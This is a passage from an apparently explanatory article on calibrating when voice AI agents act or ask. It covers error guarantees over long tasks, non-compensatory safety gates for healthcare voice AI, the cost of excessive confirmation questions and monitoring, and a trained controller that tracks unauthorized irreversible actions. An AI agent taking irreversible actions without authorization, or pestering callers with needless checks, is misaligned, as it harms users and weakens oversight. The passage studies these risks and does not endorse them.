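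Even if the guarantee held at every step, it would weaken over a long task. Without knowing how the errors depend on each other, an engineer can only add up the error rates, so 20 steps at 5% each give a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the total below 5% would require a rate of 0.25% per step. That takes at least 399 calibration examples for each step, and the prediction sets might be so large that the agent would ask almost every time. Lin and colleagues point to methods that avoid adding up separate limits by calibrating all the stages of a pipeline together, but these still need whole calls to resemble those in the calibration data.

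### Safety gates

The threshold rule weighs average losses, so many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster, which may be unacceptable in medicine. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes "non-compensatory" safety gates. A system must pass each gate before a health service uses it, and good results elsewhere can't make up for failing one.

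The proposal covers six areas:

- recognizing medically important speech
- preserving the patient's meaning
- following local clinical practice
- spotting danger and reaching a person who can help
- giving spoken advice that patients can understand and act on
- governance

Clinicians would decide in advance which failures are critical for a particular use. In Hussein's hypothetical example, a system that follows up Somali-speaking patients after surgery performs well on average but misses a warning sign, and this failure alone could prevent its deployment.

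Nobody has tested the framework, as Hussein states, and its areas, thresholds and effect on patients need study. The gates will also be hard to verify because failures are rare. If a system handles 300 recorded emergencies without missing one, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

The same idea could apply to individual actions. A rule that callers may cancel only their own bookings is a gate of this kind, because it applies no matter how confident the agent is.

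### The cost of halting too often

Each unnecessary question makes a call longer, and callers may hang up or ask for a person. Frequent questions can also become less effective. If the agent confirms every detail, callers may start saying yes without listening. When a question catches only a share $g$ of the errors, it is worth asking only if

$$(1-p)\,g\,L > c$$

If an error causes a loss of 100 and the agent is 97.4% confident, a question that catches every error reduces the expected loss by 2.6, which is more than the loss of 2 from asking. If callers catch only 70% of errors, the reduction is about 1.8 and the question is no longer worthwhile. An agent that asks needlessly about dates and email addresses can therefore make its question about the room number less valuable, because callers may check their answers less carefully.

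Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm users and operators or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Checks may also burden some callers more than others. Some of the voice agents in τ-Voice did much worse with varied accents, so an agent that asks questions whenever recognizer confidence falls below a threshold would probably question callers with those accents more often. Keypad entry and booking records could reduce the extra questions without lowering the standard for acting.

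An agent can also learn when to act and when to ask or search first. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose among asking the user, searching, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. They tried every permitted option from each of 1,036 points in simulated tasks and recorded whether the task succeeded, how much interaction it took, and whether the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorization. The controller learned to predict all three outcomes and choose the option with the best overall value.

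Each training example measured the effect of one intervention, after which the agent continued on its own. Repeated interventions created situations that the training hadn't covered, and results depended heavily on how often the controller overrode the agent. The researchers therefore made the controller withdraw for the rest of the task once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Of the five ways they tried to limit interventions, only this one still helped after they adjusted for the mix of tasks. The largest gain in the benchmark's overall score was 0.0575, with a 4-billion-parameter model.
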